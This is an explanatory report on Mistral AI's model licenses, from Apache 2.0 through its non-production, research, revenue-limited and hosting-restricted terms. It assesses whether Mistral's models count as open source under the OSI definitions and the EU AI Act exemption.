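# Mistral's Model Licenses, Arthur Mensch and the Meaning of Open-Source AI

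## Open weights, open source and Mistral's use of Apache 2.0

Mistral AI is a French company that builds large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code in response to instructions. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, founded it with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix in April 2023, though SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI releases open-source language model with 7B parameters* (2023) gives the month as May. The founders came from Google and Meta. According to the same article, Mensch had worked at Google's DeepMind unit and Lample had led the development of Meta's Llama language model.

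Mistral became known for letting anyone download its models while OpenAI and others sold access to theirs over the internet. Some Mistral licenses permit almost anything, while others prohibit commercial use or exclude large companies. People tend to call all of these models "open", and often "open source". Whether these labels are accurate depends on what the download contains, what the license permits and which definition of open source one uses.

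### What a model release contains

The core of a language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). But the weights are only part of what a developer produces, and the developer can publish or withhold each part.

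| Part | What it is | What others can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned | Run the model and fine-tune it |
| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and produces output | Run the model without writing that program themselves |
| Training code | The programs that prepared the data and trained the model | Check, repeat or alter the training |
| Training data | The text and other material the model learned from | Look for bias or leaked test questions, or train again |
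| Documentation | Research papers, and "model cards" describing a model's abilities and limits | Learn whatever the developer chose to report |

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a release more finely, into 17 components. It also separates two meanings of "open". Completeness is how many of the components the developer has released, and openness is whether the licenses on those components let others use, change and share them freely. Weights published alone under a generous license are open but very incomplete, while a release of every component under terms that forbid business use is complete but not open.

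Most developers publish weights and little else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore calls "open-weight" the more accurate term for most models that people describe as open source. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, even under a very strict license.

A license is permission from whoever holds the rights in a thing, so it covers only what the developer has released. A permissive license on a model's weights gives nobody a right to see the training data. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that those who hold rights in the training data may still bring claims despite such a license.

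### The two open source standards

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998, is the usual authority on the term "open source". It maintains a definition for software and, since 2024, one for AI.

The software standard is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), or OSD, a list of ten criteria. Four of them matter most for Mistral's licenses:

- **Free redistribution.** The license must leave everyone free to sell the program, or give it away, as part of a larger collection of programs, and may not require a royalty for such a sale.
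- **Derived works.** The license "must allow modifications and derived works", and must let people distribute these under the original terms.
- **Persons and groups.** The license "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons".
- **Fields of endeavor.** The license may not stop anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor". The OSI's own examples are business and genetic research.

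There is no exception for rich companies, competitors of the developer or uses the developer thinks harmful. Another criterion requires that the rights apply to everyone who receives the program, without an additional license.

The OSD also requires source code, in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". That form is well understood for ordinary software but much less obvious for a language model. People modify models by fine-tuning the weights, but nobody can read the weights and see why the model behaves as it does. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) recalls in its FAQ to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that nobody had a clear answer when it began work on the question.

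Its answer was the Open Source AI Definition, or OSAID, which the Open Source Initiative (2024) released on October 28, 2024. The text of the definition, from the Open Source Initiative, starts with four freedoms. Anyone must be able to use the system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". They must be able to study how it works and inspect its components, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to supply three components:

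- **Data information.** This is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". It includes where the data came from, how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it, and where others can get whatever is public or for sale.
- **Code.** This is the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed the data, under OSI-approved licenses.
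- **Parameters.** These are the weights and other settings, under OSI-approved terms.

The data requirement was the most disputed part. Some people wanted developers to publish all training data, arguing that nobody can otherwise reproduce or properly check a model. The OSI replied in its FAQ that such a rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, because the law often lets developers train on data they may not share, such as medical records. As a compromise, the OSI asks developers to share the data that anyone may freely copy, say where to find or buy other obtainable data, and describe in detail whatever they cannot share. This is still demanding, and a developer who said only that the data came from the internet would fall far short of it.

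A developer who releases only weights must still meet these requirements, because the definition applies the same test to a whole system, a model or a set of weights. This makes the OSAID different from most of the OSD. One can check a license against the OSD's criteria on persons, fields and redistribution just by reading it, but applying the OSAID also requires checking what the developer released with the license.

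Both standards rest on an unsettled legal question, which is whether copyright protects model weights. Open source licenses are mainly copyright licenses, and copyright protects human authorship, but training produces weights automatically. Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely than source code to qualify for protection. White and colleagues regard weights as data, better suited to open-data licenses than to software licenses. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no consensus on how open source principles apply to weights. This uncertainty does little harm when a license is permissive, because a user who didn't need copyright permission loses nothing by receiving it. It matters more when a license imposes restrictions.

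### What Apache 2.0 grants and requires

Apache 2.0 dates from January 2004 and was written for software. The Open Source Initiative lists it in *OSI Approved Licenses*. It is also the most common license on popular open-weight models. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues counted it on 223 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

The full text, in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, contains two grants. The copyright grant lets anyone copy the work, create new versions based on it, and distribute or sublicense either. It is free of charge, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable. The patent grant lets recipients make, use and sell the work under any patents of a contributor that the contribution would necessarily infringe. This protects users from a developer who gives away a program and later charges them for using a patented method in it.

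Under the patent grant's termination clause, a user who sues anyone, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses their own patent license for the work on the day the suit is filed. The clause does not end the copyright license.

The other conditions apply to people who distribute the work. They must include a copy of the license, mark the files they changed, and keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices. If the work came with a NOTICE file, they must also include its attributions. These conditions don't apply to a bank that runs an Apache-licensed model on its own servers and gives no copies to outsiders.

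Apache 2.0 does not limit who may use the work or for what purpose, and it does not require people to share their improvements. A company can fine-tune an Apache-licensed model, keep the new weights secret and sell access to the result. It can also distribute the new version under stricter terms of its own, as long as it follows the notice conditions for the original.

Chae and colleagues consider this a defect in a license for AI models. They argue that the broad grant and the closed list of conditions leave no room for a developer to enforce a policy against dangerous uses. That reading seems right, and the lack of such restrictions is also much of the license's appeal for businesses, which do not have to ask whether their product violates somebody's policy.

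Apache 2.0 gives users no right to trade under the developer's name, though they may use it to describe where the work came from. It also provides no warranty, so users have no assurance that the work doesn't infringe anyone's rights. This matters more than usual for a language model, because users take on a risk that depends on the training data, and they may have no way to find out what that data was.

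Apache 2.0 also does not require developers to publish source code. It permits distribution in "Source or Object form", meaning either the form people edit or a form a machine has produced from it. A release can therefore have an OSI-approved license and still lack much of what the OSAID requires.

### Mistral 7B and Mixtral

Mistral released its first model under Apache 2.0 on September 27, 2023. The announcement, Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), described a model with 7.3 billion parameters that beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, which is nearly twice its size, on every benchmark Mistral ran. Mistral wrote that "it can be used without restrictions", which is accurate except for the license's notice requirements and patent clause.

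The release included weights for a base version and a chat version, along with reference code for running the model. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes the architecture in some detail, including the number of layers and the vocabulary size, but gives no information about the sources, quantity or filtering of the base model's training data. It reports that the chat version was fine-tuned on instruction datasets publicly available on Hugging Face, with no proprietary data, but does not name the datasets.

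Mistral AI did not describe Mistral 7B's training data, although it said in a companion statement, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), that it had designed "a most sophisticated data processing pipeline" from scratch in its first three months. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) compared news articles by people with articles by models. Because the researchers could not check whether Mistral 7B had been trained on their material, they used only articles that had appeared after the model's release.

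In the same statement, Mistral committed to releasing strong open models "in parallel to developing our commercial offering", which would include proprietary models whose weights and code customers could see. The company therefore treated access to weights as separate from freedom to use them from its first release.

Mixtral 8x7B followed in December. The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time, in his blog post *Mixtral of experts*, that Mistral posted only a link to an 87-gigabyte download on December 8 and explained it three days later. Mixtral is a "mixture of experts" model. Each layer contains eight blocks of parameters, and a small network called a router picks two of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). The model has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token, so running it takes much less computation than its size suggests.

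Mistral again chose Apache 2.0 for Mixtral. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) states that the models are free for academic and commercial use. Mistral also contributed changes to vLLM, an open source program for running models, so that people could run Mixtral entirely on open source software.

Mistral disclosed slightly more about the training data than before. The announcement, Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023), gave the source as "data extracted from the open Web". The paper added that the multilingual share was significantly larger than for Mistral 7B, without giving either share. Mistral had become less open about the chat version. The paper mentions "an instruction dataset" and "a paired feedback dataset", but this time does not say that either was public.

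In that announcement, Mistral called Mixtral the strongest "open-weight model with a permissive license", which is a precise description. A few paragraphs later, it called the chat version the best "open-source model". The company has continued to use both terms.

These early licenses have outlasted the models' usefulness. The *Mistral 7B* page in Mistral AI's documentation gives March 30, 2025 as the model's retirement date but still lists the weights under Apache 2.0. Mixtral ranked 5th of 33 models at its release and now ranks 204th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *Mixtral 8x7B* page. Because models age this fast, a perpetual license is less valuable than it sounds, and users need to know which terms the next model will carry.

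### Mistral Small 3 and Mistral Large 3

In 2024 Mistral released several models under its own licenses, including the Mistral AI Research License (MRL), which limits a model to non-commercial research. It appeared to change course on January 30, 2025, when it released Mistral Small 3, a 24-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0. Willison (2025) noted that day that earlier Mistral Small models had been under the MRL.

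In its announcement, *Mistral Small 3* (2025), Mistral AI said it was "renewing our commitment to using Apache 2.0 license for our general purpose models" and would "progressively move away" from the MRL. It set no date for the move, and the commitment did not cover specialized models, such as those for completing code, which Mistral said it would continue to offer commercially. The commitment was also only a statement of intent in a blog post, which Mistral could later abandon, whereas it cannot withdraw an Apache license it has already granted. Mistral disclosed one fact about the training data, which was that it included no synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models.

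Mistral's move to Apache 2.0 was gradual. In October 2025, the company's *Model weights* page listed ten models or model families under Apache 2.0, most of them small. Mistral Large was still under the MRL.

That changed on December 2, 2025 with Mistral Large 3, a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) called it the company's most capable model to date and announced the release of both the base and instruction-tuned versions under Apache 2.0. Three smaller models, the Ministral 3 series, came out the same day under the same license. This was Mistral's widest use of the license yet, covering the flagship as well as the models that fit on a laptop.

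The scale of the release had changed much more than its contents. Mistral reported that it had trained Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. But writing for the European Open Source AI Index, which compares how much developers publish, Andreas Liesenfeld (2025) observed on the day of release that the company had again withheld the training data. Mistral released its next flagship, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026 under new terms of its own instead of Apache 2.0. These terms restrict companies that sell hosted access to models.

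## What Mistral's restricted licenses allow and forbid

Mistral has released several of its strongest downloadable models under its own licenses. Two licenses from 2024 restrict what people may use a model for, and two from 2025 and 2026 restrict which companies may use it. All four are narrower than Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use a model for anything. A company that falls outside the terms can ask Mistral for a separate commercial license. Three of the licenses leave that decision to Mistral's "sole discretion", so Mistral may refuse or set its own price.

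### The Non-Production License

Mistral AI (2024) introduced the Mistral AI Non-Production License (MNPL) on May 29, 2024, the day it released Codestral, a model for writing code. The company said the license permits use of its technology "for non-commercial purposes and to support research work". It planned to keep one family of products under Apache 2.0 and another under the MNPL.

The main restriction, clause 3.2, allows people to use the models and their derivatives only for "testing, research, Personal, or evaluation purposes in Non-Production Environments". Production means the live system that customers or staff rely on, as opposed to the copies on which developers build and test. A reply in the Hugging Face thread *Can I use the model's output code to develop software* quoted the clause to nib12345, a web developer who had asked about commercial use.

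The clause also forbids anyone to supply a model or derivative "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. This includes hosted services and products that run the model "behind a software layer", so a company cannot avoid the restriction by offering Codestral for free or through its own interface.

A startup may download Codestral and compare it with rival models on its own code to decide whether to buy a license, but it may not build the model into a product. The startup's programmers almost certainly can't use Codestral for everyday work either, even if no customer ever uses the model, because they would be using it to produce the company's software rather than to evaluate the model.

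The license is less clear about code that Codestral has already written. nib12345 worked for a company and wanted to use such code on a commercial website. Clause 3.2 names models and derivatives but not outputs, so it doesn't directly limit use of the code. But getting the code requires running the model, and writing software for a company's website is hard to describe as testing or evaluation. nib12345 was told to "stay away from these models", which seems right for anyone who writes commercial software for a living. Someone who runs a real evaluation and wants to keep one good function from it has a better case, since clause 3.2 doesn't forbid that.

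Under clause 3.3, anyone who wants to use a model or derivative for a purpose that the license does not expressly authorize must ask Mistral for permission. Most other doubtful uses are therefore forbidden unless Mistral agrees to them.

### The Research License

Later in 2024 Mistral adopted a stricter license, the MRL, for Mistral Large 2, its flagship at the time. It also used the MRL for the small Ministral 8B and for Pixtral Large, which can read images.

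Under the MRL, people may use models, derivatives and outputs only for "Research Purposes". Mistral AI defines these as "personal, scientific or academic research" that is also non-profit, non-commercial and "not directly or indirectly connected to any commercial activities or business operations". The word "indirectly" could exclude a good deal of university work. For example, a doctoral student may not qualify if a company funds the project in the hope of using the results.

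The definition explicitly excludes three kinds of activity. The first is any use by a company's employees or contractors in their daily tasks. The second is any activity intended to generate revenue, "including but not limited to any testing or proof-of-concept" (a rough first version built to find out whether an idea works). The third is any distribution by a commercial entity, paid or free, including through a hosted service.

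The exclusion of testing is the biggest practical difference from the MNPL. A startup may try out Codestral before paying for it. But it has to go to Mistral before it can download the weights of Mistral Large 2 and test whether the model is good enough for its product, because the test would serve a plan to make money.

The MRL also settles the question about outputs that clause 3.2 of the MNPL leaves open. Mistral claims no ownership of what the models write, but users may use it only for research purposes. A student who writes a program with the help of Mistral Large 2 therefore cannot turn it into a business later.

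This restriction probably binds fewer people than it appears to. A person accepts the agreement by accessing, using, modifying or distributing a model, or by creating, using or distributing a derivative, but the list does not include using an output. Someone who merely finds Mistral Large 2's output on a website has probably made no agreement with Mistral, though the person who generated it has.

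People who fine-tune an MRL model may share the result and add terms of their own, but they cannot lift the research restriction, which applies to every derivative no matter who made it. They must also state prominently that they modified the model, and they may not suggest that Mistral endorses it.

The litigation clause, 7.3, is also much harsher than its counterpart in Apache 2.0, which ends only the patent license. Under the MRL, users who sue anyone for infringing their "intellectual property or other rights" through the model lose the whole license on the day they file. Those rights include copyright, which writers and publishers are most likely to invoke over training data. A novelist who used Mistral Large 2 in her research and then sued Mistral for training on her books would have to stop using the model at once, even if she later won.

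Other clauses put further risk on the user. If Mistral ends the agreement because of a breach, the user must delete every copy of the models and derivatives. Users must also compensate Mistral for claims and losses arising from their use or distribution of a model. French law governs the agreement and only the courts of Paris can hear disputes about it, which is a lot for an academic in another country to accept in exchange for a free download.

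### The revenue limit in the modified MIT license

On December 9, 2025, Mistral released Devstral 2, a 123-billion-parameter model for coding agents, which are programs that write, run and correct code over many steps. Its license is based on the MIT license, which is short and permissive. Mistral released a smaller model, Devstral Small 2, the same day under Apache 2.0, as Willison (2026) records in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, a collection of his posts on unusual licenses.

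Like the original MIT License, Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) lets "any person" use, copy, modify, publish, sublicense and sell the model for any purpose if they keep the notices. But Mistral added a second condition, which denies all rights to users whose company or employer had "global consolidated monthly revenue" of more than $20 million in the preceding month.

For a company with steady sales, that is about $240 million a year. The limit is on revenue, so a large company can exceed it while losing money. The clause has no exception for research or testing, so a scientist at a large drug company may not try Devstral 2 on the company's computers, even though a ten-person startup may sell a product built on it.

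The limit applies month by month, with no grace period. A retailer with revenue of $15 million in most months and $30 million in December may use the model through December, loses its rights for January and regains them in February. The problem is more serious for a growing startup, which could build its product around Devstral 2 and then lose the right to run it after one very good month. It would then have to get a commercial license from Mistral, move to Mistral's hosted service or replace the model.

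The restriction also covers derivatives, modifications and combined works, "whether provided by Mistral AI or by a third party", so a bank too large to use Devstral 2 under the license may not use a small firm's fine-tuned copy of it either.

The clause is loosely drafted. It refers to a "restriction in (b)", but the license has no part (b). It is also unclear how the clause treats a small subsidiary of a large group. Consolidated revenue normally covers a company and the businesses it controls, so a subsidiary's figure would not include its parent's revenue. "Global" suggests that Mistral meant to count the whole group, but the clause does not mention affiliates.

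In 2026, Mistral applied a license of the same name to a more important model, Mistral Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion parameters and handles conversation, reasoning and code. Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) dates the model to April 28. The Decoder noted the contrast with Mistral Large 3 and Small 4, which Mistral had released under Apache 2.0. The company's January 2025 commitment to Apache 2.0 covered Medium 3.5, though it arguably did not cover Devstral 2, a specialized coding model.

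Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, describes the new license as covering commercial and non-commercial use, "with exceptions for companies with large revenue". The card does not state the revenue limit. Given the shared name, it is probably $20 million a month, but a company near that figure should check the license file. The license therefore allows a freelancer to use the model commercially. Some reports got this wrong, including one from AI Productivity, which told readers that the license "prohibits commercial use" and doesn't even cover a freelancer's automation.

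Mistral recommended Medium 3.5 only briefly. Its documentation lists the model as deprecated from October 31, 2026, and directs new users to Mistral Large 4.

### The hosting restriction on Mistral Large 4

Mistral offered Large 4 through its own service from October 6, 2026, and released the weights on October 29. The model has about a trillion parameters. In its announcement, *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, Mistral promised developers, enterprises and institutions "the power to own, customize, and control their AI".

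Mistral Large 4 comes under a new license, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), on the German site KIberblick, gives the fullest account of it. It is another modified MIT license, and it allows people to use, change, further train and pass on the model, commercially or not. People who pass on the weights only have to include the license notice. The license has no revenue limit, so a bank of any size may run Large 4 for its staff.

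The exception is for what the license calls a "Model as a Service" business. Such a business gives outsiders access to the model through a hosted endpoint or an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests) and substantial control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data. According to Cornelißen, a company that runs such a business, or whose affiliate does, needs a license from Mistral for any commercial use.

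Whether "any" is right matters for cloud companies that want to use Large 4 internally. CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) describes the rule more narrowly, as covering "Commercial Model-as-a-Service use". On that reading, a cloud company would need a license to sell access to Large 4 but not to give the model to its own programmers. On Cornelißen's reading, it would need a license for both, and his remark that internal use is free would hold only for companies without a hosting business.

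Cornelißen's version is more likely to be correct, partly because he cites a particular paragraph of the license for it. It also closely resembles a clause the Chinese developer Moonshot had put in the license for its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Under the text Willison quotes, a hosting company must make an agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose".

Moonshot's requirement applies only when a hosting company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. Mistral's has no threshold, so even a two-person firm that rents out access to Large 4 needs permission. But Cornelißen points out that Moonshot, unlike Mistral, requires very large products to display the model's name.

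The definition excludes companies that sell a product with Large 4 built into particular functions, and services that only forward requests to models somebody else runs. In the second case, the company that runs the model needs the license.

Whether something counts as a product or a hosting service depends on whether customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", a phrase the license does not define. Accounting software with a button that summarizes an invoice is fairly safe to call a product, because the customer chooses the invoice but the software company has written the instructions and fixed the task. An API that passes on whatever the customer sends is clearly Model as a Service.

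Many products fall between these two. A customer service bot lets people type anything, though hidden instructions may keep it to questions about deliveries. A general writing assistant gives its users nearly as much freedom as direct access to the model would. If free typing were enough for "meaningful control", almost every chatbot company would need a license, and the exception for built-in products would be much less useful. If it were not enough, a host could put a plain chat window in front of the model and call it a product. Cornelißen advises companies whose customers can prompt very freely to ask Mistral before they build. This is sensible, but it means relying on the judgment of a company that sells access to the same model.

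### Four users compared

The table applies each license to four users who have no separate agreement with Mistral. The student does academic research with no business connection. The startup wants to put the model in a product it sells. The bank, which has revenue far above $20 million a month, wants to use the model to search its internal documents. The cloud host sells access to models through an API. Apache 2.0 would allow all four uses.

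| User | MNPL (Codestral) | MRL (Mistral Large 2) | Modified MIT (Devstral 2) | Ecosystem License (Mistral Large 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an employer is over the revenue limit | Yes |
| Ten-person startup | Testing and evaluation only | No, not even a proof of concept | Yes, up to $20 million in monthly revenue | Yes, if customers lack "meaningful control over the inputs" |
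| Bank, internal use | Testing and evaluation only | No | No | Yes, unless it or an affiliate sells hosted access |
| Cloud host | No | No | Only up to $20 million in monthly revenue | No |

Read literally, the modified MIT license gives some doctoral students no right to use Devstral 2 even for a thesis, although the much stricter MRL would permit the same research. Its revenue clause covers "your employer" and does not say that the employer must be a business. Many universities take in more than $20 million a month, and in some countries they employ their doctoral students. Mistral was probably thinking of large companies when it wrote the clause, but a careful university lawyer would still want written confirmation.

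A small cloud host may sell access to Devstral 2, but it is unclear whether a bank may buy that access. The bank would receive the model's answers but never its weights, so it could argue that it neither exercises nor needs any rights under the license. However, the revenue restriction expressly covers models that a third party provides.

The hosting restriction on Large 4 also affects people who are allowed to run the model themselves. Even the compressed version needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). A bank can buy or rent these chips and run the weights itself. Few students or ten-person startups can afford to, so most of them will have to use the model through Mistral or a host it has licensed.

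## Whether Mistral's models count as open source

The Open Source Initiative has two relevant definitions. The Open Source Definition (OSD) applies mainly to a model's license, while the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) covers everything the developer released. The licenses of Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large 3 meet the OSD, but the models themselves fail the OSAID.

### The five licenses against the Open Source Definition

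The OSI has approved Apache 2.0. Each of Mistral's other four licenses clearly fails at least one of the OSD's criteria. That conclusion comes from comparing the license texts with the definition, not from an OSI ruling.

The MNPL and the MRL fail the open-source criterion on fields of endeavor because both exclude business use. They also fail the criterion on free redistribution because they stop people from selling the model as part of a larger collection.

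The modified MIT license for Devstral 2 fails the open-source criterion against discrimination against persons or groups, because it forbids all use by companies above a revenue limit while letting other companies use the model for any purpose. It also fails the criterion that everyone who receives a program must get the same rights without an additional license, since a company above the limit has to negotiate one.

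The Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, which covers Mistral Large 4, fails the Open Source Definition on either reading of an unclear clause. If the clause requires a separate license only for selling hosted access, it discriminates against a field of endeavor. If it requires a hosting company to get a license for any commercial use, as Cornelißen reads it, it also discriminates against a group, because it would cover work unrelated to hosting. Most users will never run into the restriction, but the definition makes no exception for restrictions that affect few people.

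Models under these four licenses also fail to meet the OSAID, which requires OSI-approved terms for the weights and freedom to use the system for any purpose without asking permission. Only the Apache 2.0 models could meet it, and whether they do depends on what Mistral released besides the weights.

### The OSI's review of Mixtral 8x7B

In 2024, mostly in May, volunteers tested the Open Source Initiative's draft definition of open-source AI on 13 systems whose developers called them open, according to the organization's final report on the process. The organizers wanted to know whether a definition that did not require developers to share their training data would still exclude models such as Llama 2 and Grok. They also wanted it to admit Pythia, a thoroughly documented research model whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States.

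Mark Collier of the OpenInfra Foundation, Jean-Pierre Lorré of the French software company LINAGORA and Cailean Osborne of the University of Oxford reviewed Mistral's model. They used version 0.0.8 of the draft, whose checklist had eleven required components. For each component, reviewers had to find the legal document that covered it and decide whether that document let everyone use, study, modify and share it.

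The validation went badly for most of the systems. Mer Joyce, who ran the process for the OSI, explained in *Initial Report on Definition Validation* (2024) that Mistral and the other developers in the new round had not taken part. The volunteers had to search for documents on their own and left many entries blank.

Someone pointed the organizers to a list of models' openness kept by a project called Opening up ChatGPT. Based on that list, they announced in the same thread that Mixtral 8x7B did not meet the draft definition, because Mistral had not published the code that prepared the model's training data under an OSI-approved license. The next post, by stefano, is dated June 6, 2024, so they had announced this by then, more than four months before the final definition.

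The OSI did not revise the result. Its final report lists Mixtral, Llama 2, Grok and Phi-2 among the models that "don't pass because they lack required components". When later asked for a fuller account, Joyce replied that the team had made little more progress without the developers. The OSI concluded from the exercise that it should keep certifying licenses, not individual AI systems, so its finding on Mixtral is informal and covers only that model.

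Information Age's *Tech giants fall short of new open source AI standard* linked Mixtral's failure to a requirement that developers supply their training data. Neither the draft nor the final definition contains that requirement, and the organizers attributed the failure to the missing code.

The procedure wasn't thorough, but the result is almost certainly right. The final OSAID still requires the code that processed the training data and a detailed description of that data. Mistral had said little more than that Mixtral's training data came from the open web. Mistral 7B fails to meet the definition for the same reasons.

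### How the European index assesses Mistral Large 3

Mistral Large 3 came out too late for the OSI's exercise. The closest thing to a review is its entry in the European Open Source AI Index, an academic database supported by the Dutch Research Council. The table is based on the April 9 version of that entry, *Mistral Large 3* (2026).

| Criterion | Finding for Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|
| Base model data | No information |
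| Data for the chat version | No information |
| Base model weights | Available |
| Weights of the chat version | Available |
| Training code | None found |
| Code documentation | None, because there is no code |
| Hardware | No information found |
| Preprint | None found |
| Peer-reviewed paper | None |
| Model card | Mainly about running the model |
| Datasheet (a standard description of a dataset) | None |
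| License | Apache 2.0 |

The index applies a broader test than the OSAID, which doesn't require a peer-reviewed paper. But two of the index's findings mean that Large 3 fails the OSAID as well. The model comes without information about its data and without training code, so it has only one of the three components the OSI asks for. Again, this is an application of the definition and not an OSI decision.

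The entry has some mistakes. Its model card link leads to a model from MiniMax, a different company. "No information" on hardware is too harsh, since Mistral said it had used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, though this falls well short of the comprehensive documentation the criterion requires. An earlier version, which the European Open Source AI Index generated in December 2025, was worse because several of its notes, including one about the conversation datasets used for fine-tuning, described Mistral 7B instead of Large 3. The April version corrected this, which made Large 3 look less open, because Mistral had disclosed more about the fine-tuning data for Mistral 7B, its first model.

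The index and the OSI's verdict on Mixtral are not independent. Andreas Liesenfeld, who writes for the index, also presented the Opening up ChatGPT project to the OSI in 2023. Two assessments with a common author are weaker evidence than two separate ones. That hardly matters here, because Mistral could refute both by pointing to the code and data descriptions said to be missing.

### The dispute over training data

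People who agree on these facts still disagree about whether Mistral's Apache 2.0 models count as open source. Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI* describes two camps. One wants developers to document every detail so that others can reproduce a model. The other uses "open source" for any model that people can easily pick up and use.

Microsoft is in the second camp. It offers Mistral Large 3 to its cloud customers and calls the model "fully open". Microsoft has a commercial reason to say so, but the label also has a serious argument behind it. With the weights and an Apache license, a hospital can run a model on its own machines, fine-tune it on its own records and keep using it whatever Mistral does later. The training data wouldn't help it do any of this. The hospital also couldn't use the data to rebuild the model, because it doesn't have the 3,000 H200 chips needed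 to train it.

Many people have used this freedom. The database that Liesenfeld writes for lists Intel's NeuralChat and Bram Vanroy's Geitje as derivatives of Mistral 7B, and Equall's Saul as a derivative of Mixtral 8x22B, a larger relative of 8x7B.

Critics reply that people can use a model without understanding it. A participant in the OSI forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* wrote that Mistral "can merrily release" weights under Apache 2.0 and benefit from "open-washing", or claiming the reputation of open source without meeting its standards. In this view, people can learn less from the weights than from any other part of a model, and users who get only the weights cannot exercise several of the basic freedoms.

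The same participant compared Mistral with BigScience, the research project behind the BLOOM model. BigScience published its code and described how it collected and prepared its data, but restricted how the weights could be used. The participant considered BLOOM more open in the ways that matter, even though its license disqualified it. The OSI's results similarly showed that BLOOM would have passed with a different license, while Mixtral would have failed under any license.

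In his comment on Mistral Large 3, Liesenfeld accuses Mistral of open-washing. He says the company conflates "open-weight" with "open-source" and draws attention away from smaller projects that publish much more, such as the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models. He adds that Mistral had recently signed an OSI letter championing open data as a European value.

Researchers can evaluate a model's performance properly without documented data, by writing new test questions or using material that appeared after the model's release, so he goes too far in saying that nobody can. But they can't tell whether a good score on an existing test came from ability or from having seen the answers. A novelist can't find out whether her books were in the training set, and a linguist can't check whether Mistral's filters removed most of the text in a regional dialect. None of these people needs to retrain the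 model, so the cost of retraining is a poor reason to withhold the data or a description of it.

The critics are therefore right about studying a model but much less convincing about modifying one. "Open source" has traditionally meant that users can do both, so applying the term to Mistral Large 3 without qualification is misleading. Still, Mistral states the model's license accurately, and its announcement uses "open weight" as well as "open-source", so a reader who knows the difference can work out what Mistral is offering.

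Some critics think the OSAID itself is too lenient because it doesn't require developers to publish their training data. One opponent quoted in The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024) wrote that the definition "damages every established understanding" of open source. A participant in the validation thread, who had compiled and run Linux kernels, feared that the OSI would weaken the term "open source" by applying it to models that people could not rebuild in the same way.

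The way the OSI reached its position gives these critics some support. In early 2024, its working groups voted on which components a system must include, and training datasets were ranked as "maybe required". By its own account, the OSI then drew the line for required components "arbitrarily" just above that category, to test whether models like Llama would qualify. Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, defended the outcome in Information Age as a "starting point" that acknowledged how hard it is to share full datasets.

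The compromise is defensible because some developers have no right to republish their data. This makes no difference for Mistral, whose models fail even the lenient standard.

### The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models

The label also has legal consequences in Europe. The OSI set itself a deadline of October 2024 to define open source AI, partly because it feared that EU regulators would otherwise write their own definition. The regulators did so anyway, and their definition is quite different from the OSI's.

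The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, a category that includes large language models. It exempts free and open-source models from three of them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of such models need not:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems, or
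- appoint a representative in the EU, which only concerns providers based elsewhere.

The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models can spare Mistral from preparing two sets of documents. The company must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

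The European Commission (2025) interpreted the exemption in guidelines of July 18, 2025. To qualify, a model's license must let everyone access, use, modify and distribute the model without payment. It may require people to give attribution or to share derivatives under comparable terms. The weights and information about the model's architecture and use must be public, but the exemption does not depend on publishing training code or data. Unlike the OSD, the guidelines also allow proportionate restrictions on uses that endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

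A model can therefore count as open source under EU law and still fail the OSAID. The table analyzes Mistral's licenses under the guidelines, but it is not a legal ruling. The guidelines themselves are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

| License | Closest point in the guidelines | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Attribution requirements are acceptable | Qualifies |
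| MNPL | Non-commercial limits disqualify a license | Fails |
| MRL | Research-only limits disqualify a license | Fails |
| Modified MIT | Charging for "use over a certain scale" is monetization | Almost certainly fails |
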